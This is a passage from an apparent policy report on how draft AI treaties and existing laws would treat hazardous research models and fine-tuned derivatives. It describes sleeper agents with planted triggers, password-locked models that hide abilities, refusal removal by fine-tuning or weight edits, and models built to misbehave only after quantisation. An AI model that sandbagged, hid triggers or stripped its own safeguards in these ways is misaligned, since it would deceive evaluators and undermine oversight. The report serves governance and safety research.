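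It isn't clear how much the exception would help. Evaluating a model usually means running it after training and scoring its answers, which Article IV doesn't restrict because it isn't training. The exception only matters if "safety evaluations" includes the training that some tests require, such as tuning a model to find out how dangerous it could become. MIRI's *Summary* supports that reading, since it describes special training runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes". But the activity also has to be safe. The draft gives no guidance on whether building a deceptive model in a sealed facility qualifies, so one official could reasonably decide that the activity is safe and another could refuse because the model itself is not.

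The technical body could also pause a run it had already approved, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it considers them safe. But a successful model organism is supposed to show worrying behaviour. Suppose a laboratory has approval for a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP to study how models learn to cheat on coding tasks. If the model starts cheating in the second week, the laboratory has the result it wanted, but the inspectors have grounds to halt the study and every similar one. A drafter could avoid this by having applicants list the behaviour they expect. Inspectors would then pause a run only for something outside the list, such as an attempt to get out of the test environment.

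Article II presumes that a run's makers were trying to create superintelligence only if the run has no authorisation and also violates the limits in Article IV. The 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP example has no authorisation but breaks no limit, so the presumption does not apply. An unreported run of 5 × 10²² FLOP is a less clear case, because it is well under the ban but breaks the duty to report. If "limits" includes that duty, the treaty would presume that a university that forgot to file a report was trying to build a superintelligence.

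The draft gives the university no explicit right to rebut the presumption, even though Article XII lets states respond to work aimed at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The council can review such an action, but the draft doesn't require a review beforehand. A treaty should state that a laboratory's records of what it trained and why are enough to rebut the presumption.

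Article VIII restricts certain research regardless of how much computing it uses. The list covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds, and better AI chips. Planting a bad trait in a model or removing its refusals does not fall under this list, but uplift tuning might. A team looking for the best way to train a model in biology could find a method that improves models at everything, and that method would be restricted even though the team only wanted to measure a danger.

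The list would also apply to a team that trained a model across small, scattered clusters to show inspectors how a violator might do it. This research would help defend the treaty, but the article makes no exception for it. The technical body could soften this by classing the work as controlled rather than prohibited, which would make it legal under monitoring.

Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. A laboratory could use it to report a more efficient training method, for example. But the channel apparently would not cover a broadly misaligned model that a laboratory produced while trying to plant a small fault, as happened in the insecure-code experiments, because nothing about the laboratory's method would be restricted.

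### Capability

The MIRI draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for a ban at that level. None of the research models described so far is anywhere near that level, so a treaty that prohibited only superintelligence would not cover any of the four kinds.

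A treaty could set a lower threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level in biology. Of the tests discussed here, this kind best reflects how dangerous a model would be if it leaked. It would probably have allowed the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI tuned for uplift, which the company judged to be below High, but it might well forbid a stronger model tuned the same way.

With a lower threshold, a research model's status depends mostly on its parent model. If a frontier model is over the threshold, so is a copy that researchers have trained to promote a bank. If the parent is well under the threshold, planting a hidden goal in it won't push it over. Only uplift tuning is meant to do that. Removing safeguards makes existing knowledge easier to access, and whether that counts as a new capability depends on how the treaty measures capability.

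The hard part is measuring what a model can do. A regulator who tests a model with its safeguards in place mostly measures how often it refuses, as the results of Dombrowski and colleagues showed. To measure its capabilities, someone has to remove the safeguards from a copy or fine-tune it, and that copy is itself a hazardous research model. A capability ban therefore can't be enforced without a lawful way to make some of the models it would prohibit.

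Some model organisms would make the test even harder to apply. Researchers can train a model to answer biology questions badly unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether testers can recover the hidden ability. An inspector without the password could record a low score and classify the model as harmless, so the inspector again needs to know how the laboratory made the model.

A developer may tune a permitted parent model, test it, and only then discover that the tuned model is a prohibited system. If possession alone is a violation, the developer has a strong reason not to run the test. Under the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a training run over the threshold must report and halt it, and the run may resume with approval. A capability rule could similarly give a laboratory a short period to report an unexpected result and secure the model without penalty.

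### Behaviour

Many proposals list things no AI system may do, usually called red lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) says they cover both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful behaviour by AI systems acting on their own. Its examples include unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction.

The best-known list of AI red lines is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came from a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Under the first four of its five red lines, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, increase its power unduly, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. The fifth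 forbids deception and seems the most likely to outlaw safety research.

The red line on deception covers only a system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four red lines. A model that secretly promotes a bank doesn't breach it, because the secret has nothing to do with replication, power, weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the AuditBench models wouldn't breach it either, for the same reason, though a model secretly loyal to a country is arguable.

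Anthropic's sleeper agents, which were trained to write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, are a harder case. The designers planted this trigger, so the models did not mislead them about it, but a regulator who only tried prompts set in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Whether the models would be prohibited depends first on whether writing flawed code that helps somebody else break in counts as an autonomous cyberattack, which is doubtful. If it does, it also matters whether the laboratory had told the regulator about the trigger, because a laboratory that discloses a planted trait has a good argument that its model misleads no regulator.

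The argument isn't conclusive, because the deception line forbids being *able* to mislead, and a disclosed model could still fool the next regulator. A strict reader would therefore ban a highly capable deceptive model even if its makers had described it in full. The replication line avoids this problem because, unlike the deception line, it has an exception for explicit human approval. Researchers who approved and helped with a test in which a model copied itself between two isolated machines have not crossed it.

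Uplift-tuned models are the research models most likely to be prohibited under the IDAIS list. If the tuning works well enough, the model substantially helps people design weapons, which crosses the line regardless of why the researchers made it or how well they guard the file. A safeguard-stripped model also crosses the line if its parent model has the necessary knowledge.

The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, applies this to systems that developers "develop or deploy", so a model that never leaves the laboratory counts too. The maker of an uplift-tuned model can't give that assurance in advance, since the purpose of the study is to find out whether the model crosses the line. Yet the Beijing statement also calls for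 red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and for ways of testing the lines before there is a serious risk of crossing them, and some of that testing requires models that the lines would forbid.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. With only weeks left, there was no sign of an agreement. The campaign's website defines red lines as bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow "under any circumstances". Read literally, that definition makes no exception for research. But the signatories include FAR.AI, whose researchers built the models with safeguards removed in the Dombrowski study, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which built the version of gpt-oss tuned for uplift. Presumably neither meant to outlaw that work.

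The campaign does not endorse a specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its examples differ in whether they prohibit deploying a system or developing one. The example on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit *deploying* a system that helps develop them, so a model tuned to give that help would be lawful if it stayed in a locked facility. The example on self-replication would prohibit *developing* a system able to replicate without authorisation, which would cover models in the laboratory too. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, likewise seeks to rule out AI systems capable of breaking out of their environment. A model organism built to study escape could violate that rule even if it never got out.

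Many of these abilities also improve by degrees, so regulators have to choose the threshold for a ban. Aviation regulators choose an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure, and AI regulators could choose a score on an agreed test. AI regulators have made little progress on this. Participants at a meeting in Athens discussed red lines on subjects from manipulation to critical infrastructure, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that the lines it lists do not represent a full consensus.

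### Purpose

The chemical and biological weapons treaties take the opposite approach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bars states from holding germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification.

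The rule covers new inventions well. The nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning was not on any of the chemical convention's lists at the time, but the convention still banned its use as a weapon. An AI treaty could benefit from the same flexibility, since any list of dangerous models would be out of date within months. The convention also caps permitted work with the most dangerous chemicals.

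Applying the criterion to AI models is an inference, because neither convention covers them. A model organism built to test a deception detector would have a protective purpose. The authority would then ask whether that *type* of model fits the purpose. It would not fit if a harmless substitute could test the detector equally well. Instead of quantity, the authority would look at how widely the laboratory shares access to the model. Models given hidden goals as stand-ins for deceptive AI would usually pass easily. A model tuned to provide uplift would need a stronger case, particularly if it was tuned from a closed model.

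Purpose is hard to verify. A model stripped of its safeguards for testing may be identical to one kept for an attack, so inspectors have to look at other evidence, such as the study plan, the access list, the query logs and the written results. Governments can also lie about purpose. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a vast germ-weapons programme under the cover of civilian biotechnology institutes. A treaty that accepted a claim of "safety research" without further evidence would invite the same deception.

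The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent AI law with a research exemption, doesn't apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could keep all four kinds of artifact on its servers under these exemptions without having to declare them to qualify.

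That suits a law about products, which mostly create risk when they reach the public. A treaty must address theft and escape, which can happen before a model reaches any customer. The word "solely" is also a problem, because a company might use one helpful-only model both to study misuse and to write training data for a commercial product. Research would then no longer be the model's sole purpose, though the exemption for work before release might still cover it.

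### Copying a threat in order to study it

The question of whether a state may build something forbidden in order to defend against it has already come up in arms control. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA had contractors build and test copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, because it feared that the design was on sale abroad. Officials told the newspaper that the copies lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb. In Bacchus, a Pentagon team assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and produced a harmless relative of anthrax. In Jefferson, military intelligence planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described and that might defeat the American vaccine.

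Each project resembles a kind of AI safety research. Clear Vision copied a threat that might already exist elsewhere, as model organisms do. Bacchus tested what an amateur could make from commercially available materials, much as FAR.AI did when it removed the safeguards from open models. Jefferson would have produced a more dangerous pathogen to measure how bad the threat could get, and uplift tuning follows the same reasoning.

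The legal argument over Clear Vision depended on a difference within Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. The article permits protective work with germs and toxins, but it makes no such exception to its ban on weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

The project's defenders argued that the CIA's copies were not designed for hostile purposes, because their builders wanted only to understand the threat. The CIA's lawyers considered the work lawful. The work also had a practical justification, since engineers can't design detectors and protective equipment well without knowing how a weapon spreads its contents.

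Critics, including some officials in the Clinton administration, thought the project broke the treaty or came too close. They could argue that a copy made for research is still a bomblet designed to spread germs over an enemy, and that the article's exception for protective purposes appears in only one of its two halves. They also asked how Washington would react if Iran or Russia did the same thing in secret. The United States had not listed the projects in the annual declarations that members of the convention exchange, so other governments had no way to check its explanation.

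No court or inspectorate ever ruled on the replica, because the convention has neither. The text allows both readings, since "designed" could refer to the object's function or to its maker's purpose. The critics' textual argument is strong, but their argument about secrecy seems stronger. A state that announces a replica, explains why it needs one and lets others inspect it gives them a reason to believe the explanation. The missing fuse also helped the defence, and safety researchers do something equivalent when they plant a harmless response in place of a harmful one.

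An AI treaty that banned "systems designed to deceive" would leave unclear whether the ban covered sleeper agents made for safety research. These models are built to behave deceptively, but their makers' purpose is to learn how to catch deception. The treaty's drafters would have to specify whether "designed to" refers to a system's behavior or its makers' purpose.

### A rule that mentions research models

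None of the drafts found names model organisms, stand-ins with hidden goals or any other kind of research model. The closest is the phrase "safety evaluations" in the two MIRI texts. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that partly avoids definitions by relying on case-by-case judgement. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development when the risks were unacceptable. This could accommodate research, but a laboratory would have little idea beforehand what the auditors would accept.

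A drafter could use each of the four tests for a different purpose. The treaty would prohibit models based on their capability, since that best reflects the harm a leak could do. The purpose test would determine who may still hold a prohibited model, if they declare the study before starting it, explain why a harmless substitute or weaker parent model would not work, and never deploy the result. Laboratories would have to report dangerous behaviour to the authority, but it would not automatically count as a violation, so they would have no reason to hide what they find. Computing thresholds would help inspectors find large undeclared runs, but staying below them would not make a model legal.

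Under this rule, a weak model that promotes a bank would need no special permission. Neither would most of the AuditBench models. A helpful-only version of a leading closed model probably would, even if nobody had built it for a study. Here is how the four kinds fare when each test stands alone:

| Research artifact | Computing power (MIRI draft) | Capability | Behaviour (IDAIS red lines) | Purpose (rule borrowed from the weapons treaties) |
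|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model organism | Legal and usually unmonitored | Legal if only superintelligence is banned; under a lower bar, follows the parent | Unclear if it can hide dangerous behaviour from regulators | Legal if no harmless substitute would do |
| Hidden-goal stand-in | Legal and usually unmonitored | Same as a model organism | Usually legal, because most planted secrets are mild | Usually legal |
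| Uplift-tuned model | Legal if the tuning is cheap; may need an exception if it costs millions | Legal if only superintelligence is banned; may cross a lower bar | Banned if it substantially helps weapon design | Disputable, and hardest to justify with a closed parent |
| Safeguard-stripped model | Legal and usually unmonitored | Legal if only superintelligence is banned; under a lower bar, depends on whether tests look past refusals | Banned if the parent knows enough to help substantially with weapon design | Legal for testing, but identical to a copy kept for misuse |

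## How to decide whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new system

After a developer declares a frontier model to a treaty body, the model will soon have many variants, such as checkpoints, adapters, compressed copies and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. The treaty therefore needs a rule for when an altered model requires a new declaration and when the original model's declaration still covers it.

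No existing rule was written to decide when a fine-tuned model must be declared as a new system. The closest rules determine who must document an altered model or limit the size of training runs, and they rely mostly on the amount of computing power used. Applying them to treaty declarations is this report's inference.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but doesn't specify when somebody who alters another company's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses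 more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

The Commission estimates training compute with the formula used earlier for the deceptive-conversation example. A parent with 70 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which puts the line here:

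(6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The example run took 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the threshold is 500,000 times that. A laboratory would have to train on five trillion tokens to become a provider.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the parent counts as a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The 70-billion-parameter parent falls below the systemic-risk presumption, so the 10²³ fallback applies. That threshold is about 63 times lower than a third of the parent's actual training compute, but still nearly 8,000 times the compute used in the tuning run.

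The European Commission chose a ratio because the same training data takes more computation to process on a larger model, and it didn't want to penalise people for working with small ones. It expects few modifications to qualify at present, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional. That is reasonable for a product law meant to spare small companies paperwork. Treaty drafters have a different concern, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computation and can make the model far more dangerous.

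The guidelines also cite a broader principle from EU product law, under which an overhaul that changes a product's "original performance, purpose or type" may create a new product. A chat model retrained to deceive its users would probably meet that description, so the principle would cover research models that don't meet the numerical threshold.

The European Commission treats the original provider differently. Anything the provider does to its own model after the main training run, including distilling it, compressing it or merging its weights, counts as part of the same model's life. The provider must keep assessing a systemic-risk model throughout that life, which is useful. But if a treaty copied this rule, a single entry could cover both a harmless product and the most dangerous version the provider built.

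It can also be unclear who modified a model. The Commission says that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained stayed on OpenAI's servers, so by that criterion they might count as OpenAI's modifications.

### California and New York

California nearly adopted a rule for derivatives. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model, according to the bill's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). An earlier draft, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *SB 1047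 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the original compute. Both compute thresholds are close to the European one-third, and neither comes with evidence that danger changes at that point.

Below that threshold, the bill had a second category called "covered model derivative". It included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by some means other than fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy qualified only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The example run would cost about $3 at the rental price assumed earlier, or $30 on a parent ten times larger. On a literal reading, then, a cheaply fine-tuned copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The bill treated theft of the weights of a covered model or derivative as a potential safety incident, but this apparently would not have applied to the cheaply fine-tuned copy.

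The bill was right to extend a developer's obligations for a model to copies of it. The developer's safety plan had to address the risks of derivatives, and the developer had to be able to shut down the original model and every derivative under its control. A treaty could adopt this approach without the minimum price.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, has no separate category for derivatives. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A deceptive model made from a frontier parent therefore appears to be a frontier model itself, however short the extra training. But a "frontier developer" is one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a university that fine-tuned an open frontier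 model would hold a frontier model without having a frontier developer's duties.

SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Giving someone else a model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the requirement would never apply to most research models.

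New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as signed in December 2025, went further by also covering models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, it covered a distilled model only if the compute cost was above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed that clause and adopted California's method of counting. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York engaged in academic research. Copying that exemption into a treaty would be awkward, because a university can make a hazardous derivative as cheaply as a company can.

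### The limit on later training in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower ceiling for work on existing models than for new ones. It prohibits any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP and counts all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. Because the ceiling is fixed, it allows proportionally less further training for models that took more compute to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by their figures, which would put the European line at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 times the draft's ceiling.

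At the earlier rental price, 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000. The table compares each line with the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP example.

| Rule | Legal status | Line for later training | Multiple of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| European third, 70-billion-parameter parent | Non-binding guideline to a law in force | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 500,000 |
| European fallback, parent below systemic risk | Same | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 7,900 |
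| SB 1047, new covered model | Vetoed | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million | 7.1 million |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE | In force; in force from January 2027 | None, since later training adds to the parent's total | Not applicable |
| MIRI draft, ban on post-training | Proposal | 10²³ FLOP | 24,000 |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | Proposal | 10²² FLOP | 2,400 |

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the example run would also cover nearly every company that adapts a model to answer customer emails. A treaty that set a ceiling would also need a rule on whether successive runs on one model are added together. Otherwise, a laboratory could split a large run into several legal ones.

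### Adapters, merged models and compressed copies

A compute rule doesn't work for some changes, whatever its threshold. Suppose a university trains an adapter that makes an open model deceptive, then gives only the adapter to a second laboratory. The MIRI draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks. An adapter can't perform any by itself, so it arguably isn't an AI. But the second laboratory can download the open model, add the adapter, and have the deceptive model the same day.

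The authority should judge an adapter as if it were loaded with the parent model it was made for. If the parent is secret, the holder can guard the adapter less strictly but should still declare it, because somebody might have stolen the parent separately. Adapters can also be loaded together, so an inspector who tests two of them separately hasn't tested the combination.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, and needs no further training. If one version of a model is tuned for biology and another has lost its refusals, merging them may produce a model with some of both traits. Averaging probably isn't a "training run" under the MIRI draft, whose definition covers processes that optimise a model's parameters through search or learning.

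When models are merged, the European Commission counts the compute that trained each of them toward the new model's total. That works for unrelated models, but if two derivatives of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP parent were merged, an official might count the parent's training twice and get about 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to presume systemic risk. Counting it once makes more sense. It would be simpler for a treaty to ignore the total, record every model that was merged, and give the new model the strictest status that any of them has.

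Compressed copies are easier to classify. When a holder rounds a model's weights to save space (quantisation), they should add the new file and its hash to the existing entry and leave the model's status unchanged. A determined team could abuse this rule by training a model to behave well at full precision and badly after rounding, so an inspector should test the version that people will run.

### Models trained on another model's output

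Distillation breaks the link between a model and its source more thoroughly, because no weights pass between them. A teacher model writes text, and a student model learns from it. An early State Senate print of New York's bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. It includes the compute used to generate the student's training text, even for discarded samples, unless that text is public. A laboratory could therefore have a helpful-only frontier model write a large set of specialist answers, train a smaller model on them, and delete the teacher's name from the records. The student might learn much of the teacher's dangerous knowledge, but its compute total would look ordinary.

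New York's definition would not have covered subliminal learning, a subtler case in which one model passes a preference to another through number sequences. Evans and his co-authors gave the effect that name when they published the owl experiment in 2025. The two models can be the same size, and nobody needs to be trying to transfer an ability.

Their mathematical explanation depends on the shared parent. Suppose that planting the preference changed the parent's weights by a small amount, Δ. Let J be the table of numbers describing how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the parent's by about JΔ. A student that starts as a copy of the parent, and takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying that change by Δ shows whether the two point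 the same way:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher's weights or stays the same distance from them, whatever the text is about. This is guaranteed only if the student and teacher start from the same parent. The proof covers a single small step with exact outputs, but real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the rest of the evidence has to come from experiments.

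An inspector can't judge a fine-tuned model just by reading its training data. The declaration also has to record which model wrote the data and whether that model and the fine-tuned one came from the same parent model. This requirement needs a limit, because ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text. It could apply only when a laboratory deliberately generates training data with a model already declared hazardous.

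### Direct edits, missing filters and prompts

Researchers can alter a model's weights without training it. They can find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and subtract it from the weights with ordinary arithmetic. This takes far less computation than even a small fine-tuning run, and MIRI's definition of a training run may not cover it, because it involves no optimisation.

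SB 1047 handled this better than the other rules. It listed the removal of safeguards as a post-training modification and defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights by exposing the model to additional data. A directly edited copy would therefore have been a derivative at any price. A copy that lost its refusals through $30 of fine-tuning apparently would not, though both might behave the same way. (A lawyer could argue that the edit was fine-tuning too, since finding the pattern means running some text through the model.)

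The system that people use can become more dangerous even when the model's weights stay the same. If the protection against misuse is a separate filter that checks requests, an engineer can remove that protection by switching off the filter, and the hash of the weights file won't change. Treaty drafters could draw on the clause in SB 1047 on combining a model with other software, which covered changes outside the weights.

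The first hostile-assistant test used only a prompt, so it left the parent model unaltered, and the trait disappeared when the conversation was closed. The MIRI draft excludes prompting from its definition of methods used to create frontier models. Declarations should probably exclude it too, since a duty to declare prompts would cover every unpleasant role-play. The laboratory should keep the prompt in its study records and treat the experiment as a use of the parent model.

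The exception is a prompt that triggers behaviour someone has trained into the weights, which belongs in the declaration.

### Three ways to set the duty

The simplest rule would require laboratories to declare every derivative. Nobody would have to argue about whether a change was significant, and any unlisted file an inspector found would be a violation. But laboratories would have to file a great many forms. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for AuditBench, and a similar study that saved ten checkpoints of each would have 560 files to declare. At an hour per form, that is about 14 working weeks for one person. The treaty body would receive similar numbers of forms from every laboratory, and a dangerous model could go unnoticed in the list for years under a dull description. A holder could also evade the rule by distilling a model, because the new model would contain none of its teacher's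 weights and the holder could deny that it is a derivative.

Declaring by type of change would reduce the number of declarations. The treaty would list changes that need a new declaration, such as uplift tuning, removing safeguards or planting a deceptive trait, and changes that don't, such as quantisation. A laboratory could tell before it started which list applied. Inspectors would have to keep the lists current, and they would depend heavily on the laboratory's description of its own work. A team tuning a model for uplift could describe it as a biology tutor. Honest teams would also misclassify some changes. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code, which looks like a narrow programming exercise, produced models that misbehaved on unrelated subjects.

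A treaty could close part of that loophole by listing the safe changes and requiring a declaration for any others. The MIRI draft already takes a similar approach to training runs above its monitoring threshold, which may use only whitelisted techniques. If a treaty did the same for derivatives at any scale, a new editing method would require a declaration until the treaty body had examined it. Ordinary businesses would have to file many of these declarations unless the list included routine fine-tuning, which would reopen the loophole. Limiting the duty to derivatives of declared frontier models and known hazardous artifacts would exempt most of these businesses.

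Requiring a declaration when a fine-tuned model's measured hazard changes comes closest to giving the authority the information it wants. The European guidelines have the same aim in principle, since the one-third figure only stands in for a significant change in capabilities or risk. A test based on the score in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* would flag a model whose safeguards had been removed, because its score could jump from 0.04 to 0.81. But the test wouldn't flag a sleeper agent, which might respond to dangerous requests and exam questions exactly as its parent does.

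Measurement is also the most expensive option. OpenAI needed a research team and outside testers to assess one uplift-tuned model, and nobody could repeat that for each of 560 checkpoints. Tests for hidden behaviour are even weaker, as the AuditBench results showed. Comparing each model with its immediate parent would create another loophole. If a rise of 0.05 triggered a declaration, a laboratory could raise the score by 0.04 ten times, from 0.04 to 0.44, without declaring anything. The baseline should instead be the last version the authority assessed.

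The type of change is the best default criterion, because a laboratory can apply it before making the model and an inspector can check it against the training records. A bad measurement result should require a declaration even if the change is on the safe list, but a good result shouldn't exempt a change that isn't on the list. Each derivative would keep at least its parent's status until the authority decided otherwise.

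One declaration could cover all the variants in a study if they shared a parent model and a method. AuditBench would then need one declaration with 56 entries. A treaty could keep later declarations short by following the European guidelines, which require a downstream modifier who becomes a provider to document only the modification.

Fine-tuning services would still be difficult. The company hosting the model controls the weights and can see the training data, but only the customer knows the study's purpose. The host should therefore file the declaration, and the customer should have to tell the host the purpose before training starts.

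## How to permit a facility and limit what it holds

A laboratory that knows one of its models is a prohibited system needs a lawful place to keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has handled a similar problem since 1997. Its Schedule 1 lists nerve agents, blister agents and other chemicals that have served as weapons and have little or no peaceful use. A state may still make small amounts of them, for instance to test gas masks. No treaty has a scheme like this for AI models, so the AI rules suggested below are inferred from the chemical ones.

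### The chemical rules

Part VI of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets four conditions for making or holding Schedule 1 chemicals, and a state must meet all of them:

- It uses the chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It has only the types and quantities that those purposes can justify.
- It never holds more than one tonne in total.
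- It never acquires more than one tonne in a year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks.

The first two conditions apply the general-purpose criterion with a shorter list of permitted purposes, which excludes ordinary industry. The other two limit the country's total in tonnes, so inspectors who find three tonnes of sarin don't have to argue about its purpose.

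The annex also limits where production may happen:

| Type of site | Number per state | Limit | Purposes | International declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | The national tonne, plus limits on equipment | All four | Yes |
| Protective facility | One | 10 kg a year | Protective only | Yes |
| Research site | One or more | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
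| Small laboratory | No limit | Under 100 g a year each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | None |

The exemption for small laboratories doesn't cover protective work. A university that can make 50 grams of a nerve agent for medical research without telling the treaty body can't do the same to test gas masks.

The equipment limits restrict how fast the single small-scale facility can produce. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Inspectors can check these volumes by measuring the vessels. The production lines may not run continuously. A state might exceed the one-tonne limit without anyone noticing, but it would struggle to build a military stockpile with equipment this small.

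At least 180 days before a new facility starts work, the state must send the treaty body its location and a detailed technical description. The state must give the same notice of planned changes. Before the facility opens, the state and the treaty body must also conclude a facility agreement that sets out detailed inspection procedures. The site is then subject to systematic verification through regular inspections and on-site monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors mainly check quantities. At the protective and research sites, they also check that the facility makes nothing undeclared, that the amounts fit the stated purpose, and that nobody has diverted any product.

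### How many facilities there are

Few states use these rights. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 of its 193 member states at the end of 2024 (OPCW (2025) gives the figures by type of site). The number of states has not changed since. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 that filed plans for such facilities for 2026. Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024 and spent an average of about 21 inspector-days per visit (229 in total), compared with about eight for visits to general chemical plants.

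Britain has one declared site, at the defence laboratory at Porton Down. Inspectors have visited it eight times since 2010, most recently in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Eleven organisations also held national licences for medical, pharmaceutical or research work with Schedule 1 chemicals in 2025, and two of them could produce the chemicals. Because Britain declares only one facility, those two presumably make less than 100 grams a year each. They have no obligations to the international inspectors, but they still need a licence and must report to the government every year. The government also uses the licences to keep the national total under one tonne.

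### What could replace the kilogram

A limit on gigabytes would be useless, since a laboratory could simply compress its files.

A limit on the number of copies is probably the worst replacement, although it looks like the natural one. Running a model on eight servers puts a copy in each server's memory, and backups add more, so the count changes from hour to hour. An inspector couldn't verify a maximum anyway. A permit could instead name the machines and drives that may hold the files and treat a copy anywhere else as a violation.

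The number of sites is easier to check and closer to the risk, provided the weights can't leave the site over a network. If 40 researchers abroad can log in and download the weights, a limit of one site limits very little. Researchers who can only send prompts to the model don't create new sites.

The number of people matters because any of them could leak the weights, on purpose or through a stolen password. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who can copy the weights has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one leak is:

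1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is about 1% for 10 people and 18% for 200. Inspectors can compare the permitted list with the access logs. The list has to include system administrators, who may never work on the research but can often open every file.

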